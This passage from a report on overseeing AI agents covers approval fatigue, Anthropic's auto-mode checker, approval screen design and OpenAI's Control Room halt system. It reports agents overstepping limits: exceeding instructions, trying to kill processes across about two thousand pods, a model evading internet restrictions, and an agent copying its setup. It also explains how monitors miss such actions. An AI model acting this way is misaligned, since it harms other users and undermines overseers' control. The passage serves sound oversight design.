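The main objection to asking for approval often is that people stop reading the prompts, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most of the commands were probably harmless.

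In a controlled experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and at one point in each session the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic checker, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 and still let 110 dangerous commands through.

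Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers may also have been less careful in a test environment than with their own code. But this does not easily explain the drop from 17% to 5%, because the setting was equally artificial throughout.

Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. If a site asks about every small job, its users may turn off the prompts for large ones too.

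One option is to ask users less often, about larger decisions, and to describe those decisions better. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they seem to consider plans more carefully, though many of those rejections may only mean that the user wanted a different approach. Asking less often is not enough by itself, since testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The experiment didn't test whether a clearer description would have helped.

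Another way to ask less often is to let software handle routine cases. If Claude Code's auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or ends the process if nobody is available. In an earlier test, auto mode's checker missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, sometimes because the user had approved something similar before. That is another reason to tie each approval to one exact design. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

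### What an approval screen should show

If a permission prompt shows only the command for submitting a script, the approver can't tell whether the script will start one run or 1,200. They need the total cost, the most the job could use under its enforced limits, and what has changed since the last approved version.

Suppose a person has approved the 180-run sweep from the earlier example, and the agent now wants to restore the two model widths it had dropped and add a fourth seed. Each run still has a 30-minute limit, a 5 GB disk quota and no retries. The project has 300 GPU-hours left. The screen could show:

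| | Approved version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Model widths | 2 | 4 |
| Seeds | 3 | 4 |
| Runs | 180 | 480 |
| Expected GPU-hours | 36 | 96 |
| Most GPU-hours it can use | 90 | 240 |
| Most storage it can use | 900 GB | 2.4 TB |
| GPU-hours left in the worst case | 210 | 60 |

The new version is expected to use less than the 100-hour cap, so it would look routine on a screen that showed only that figure. In the worst case, it could use most of the remaining budget. The first two rows show which changes caused the increase, so the approver could allow the extra widths and refuse the extra seed.

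The validator should calculate these figures, and the screen should keep them separate from the agent's reasons for the request. Anthropic's checker doesn't receive the agent's messages, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. A person needs to know what an experiment is for, but a persuasive explanation shouldn't replace the figures.

The Toronto approval card could also show the instrument time. The team's simulations assumed 15 minutes per injection, so 20 injections would take five hours. Raising the limit to 30 would add as much as two and a half hours. With an amendment screen showing those figures, the researcher could have approved the change in a moment, and it would have stayed within the approval process.

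### Stopping a job

A person also has to be able to stop a job after approving it, but may not know anything is wrong, because a stuck job can look like a slow one. In a test of PegasusAI Studio, a step that usually takes seconds occupied a place on a machine for forty minutes while the page showed no failure. Studio now flags any step that has run for at least ten minutes and five times its usual duration.

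On a cluster, users can normally cancel their own jobs, and administrators can cancel anyone's. An agent using a user's account can therefore cancel jobs it didn't start. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. In another incident, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of containers) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A sensible rule is to let an agent cancel a job it started, identified by its job number, and to hold any request to cancel other jobs or a large batch for a person to approve.

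How quickly a halt takes effect depends on where the software enforces it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company supervises its models from training to release. One safeguard is Control Room, a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In *Stopped in 35 secs*, Raj (2026) explains that each job gets an ID when it starts. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether that ID may continue. After a halt order, the software refuses every new request from that job.

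The delay comes from a cache that lets the software reuse recent answers instead of checking with Control Room each time. If Control Room fails, the software rejects all requests. OpenAI put the check there rather than in the experiments' own code because researchers change that code often and a faulty experiment might fail to stop when ordered to.

OpenAI can stop any experiment with its models in 35 seconds, but that doesn't include the time it takes to decide to stop it. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI got around its internet restrictions. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run failed to stop automatically, and there was confusion about whether it should have. Someone ended it by hand two and a half hours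 later.

Halting by default can prevent that kind of delay. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports an OpenAI rule under which staff halt a flagged process unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the rule had applied in September, it would have ended the run about two hours sooner. The same approach suits a job that seems to be wasting GPUs if the job saves its work regularly, because a mistaken halt then loses only the progress since the last save.

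Stopping an agent's model doesn't necessarily stop the jobs it has launched. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a process may keep running after Control Room cuts off its model output. In the DN42 case, cutting off the model would have prevented the agent from creating more copies of its setup, but Amazon would have kept charging for the machines already running, at an average of about $270 an hour. A complete halt also requires cancelling the agent's queued and running jobs and shutting down anything it has rented. This is much easier if every launch went through the same software, because that software can list them all.

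Some work should finish even after a halt. The Toronto laboratory's emergency stop blocks new submissions but lets the instrument complete an injection under way. The team never used the emergency stop during the campaign, so it remains untested in physical operation. A site can test its own halt controls on a harmless job and check whether the job's processes end and its GPUs become free.
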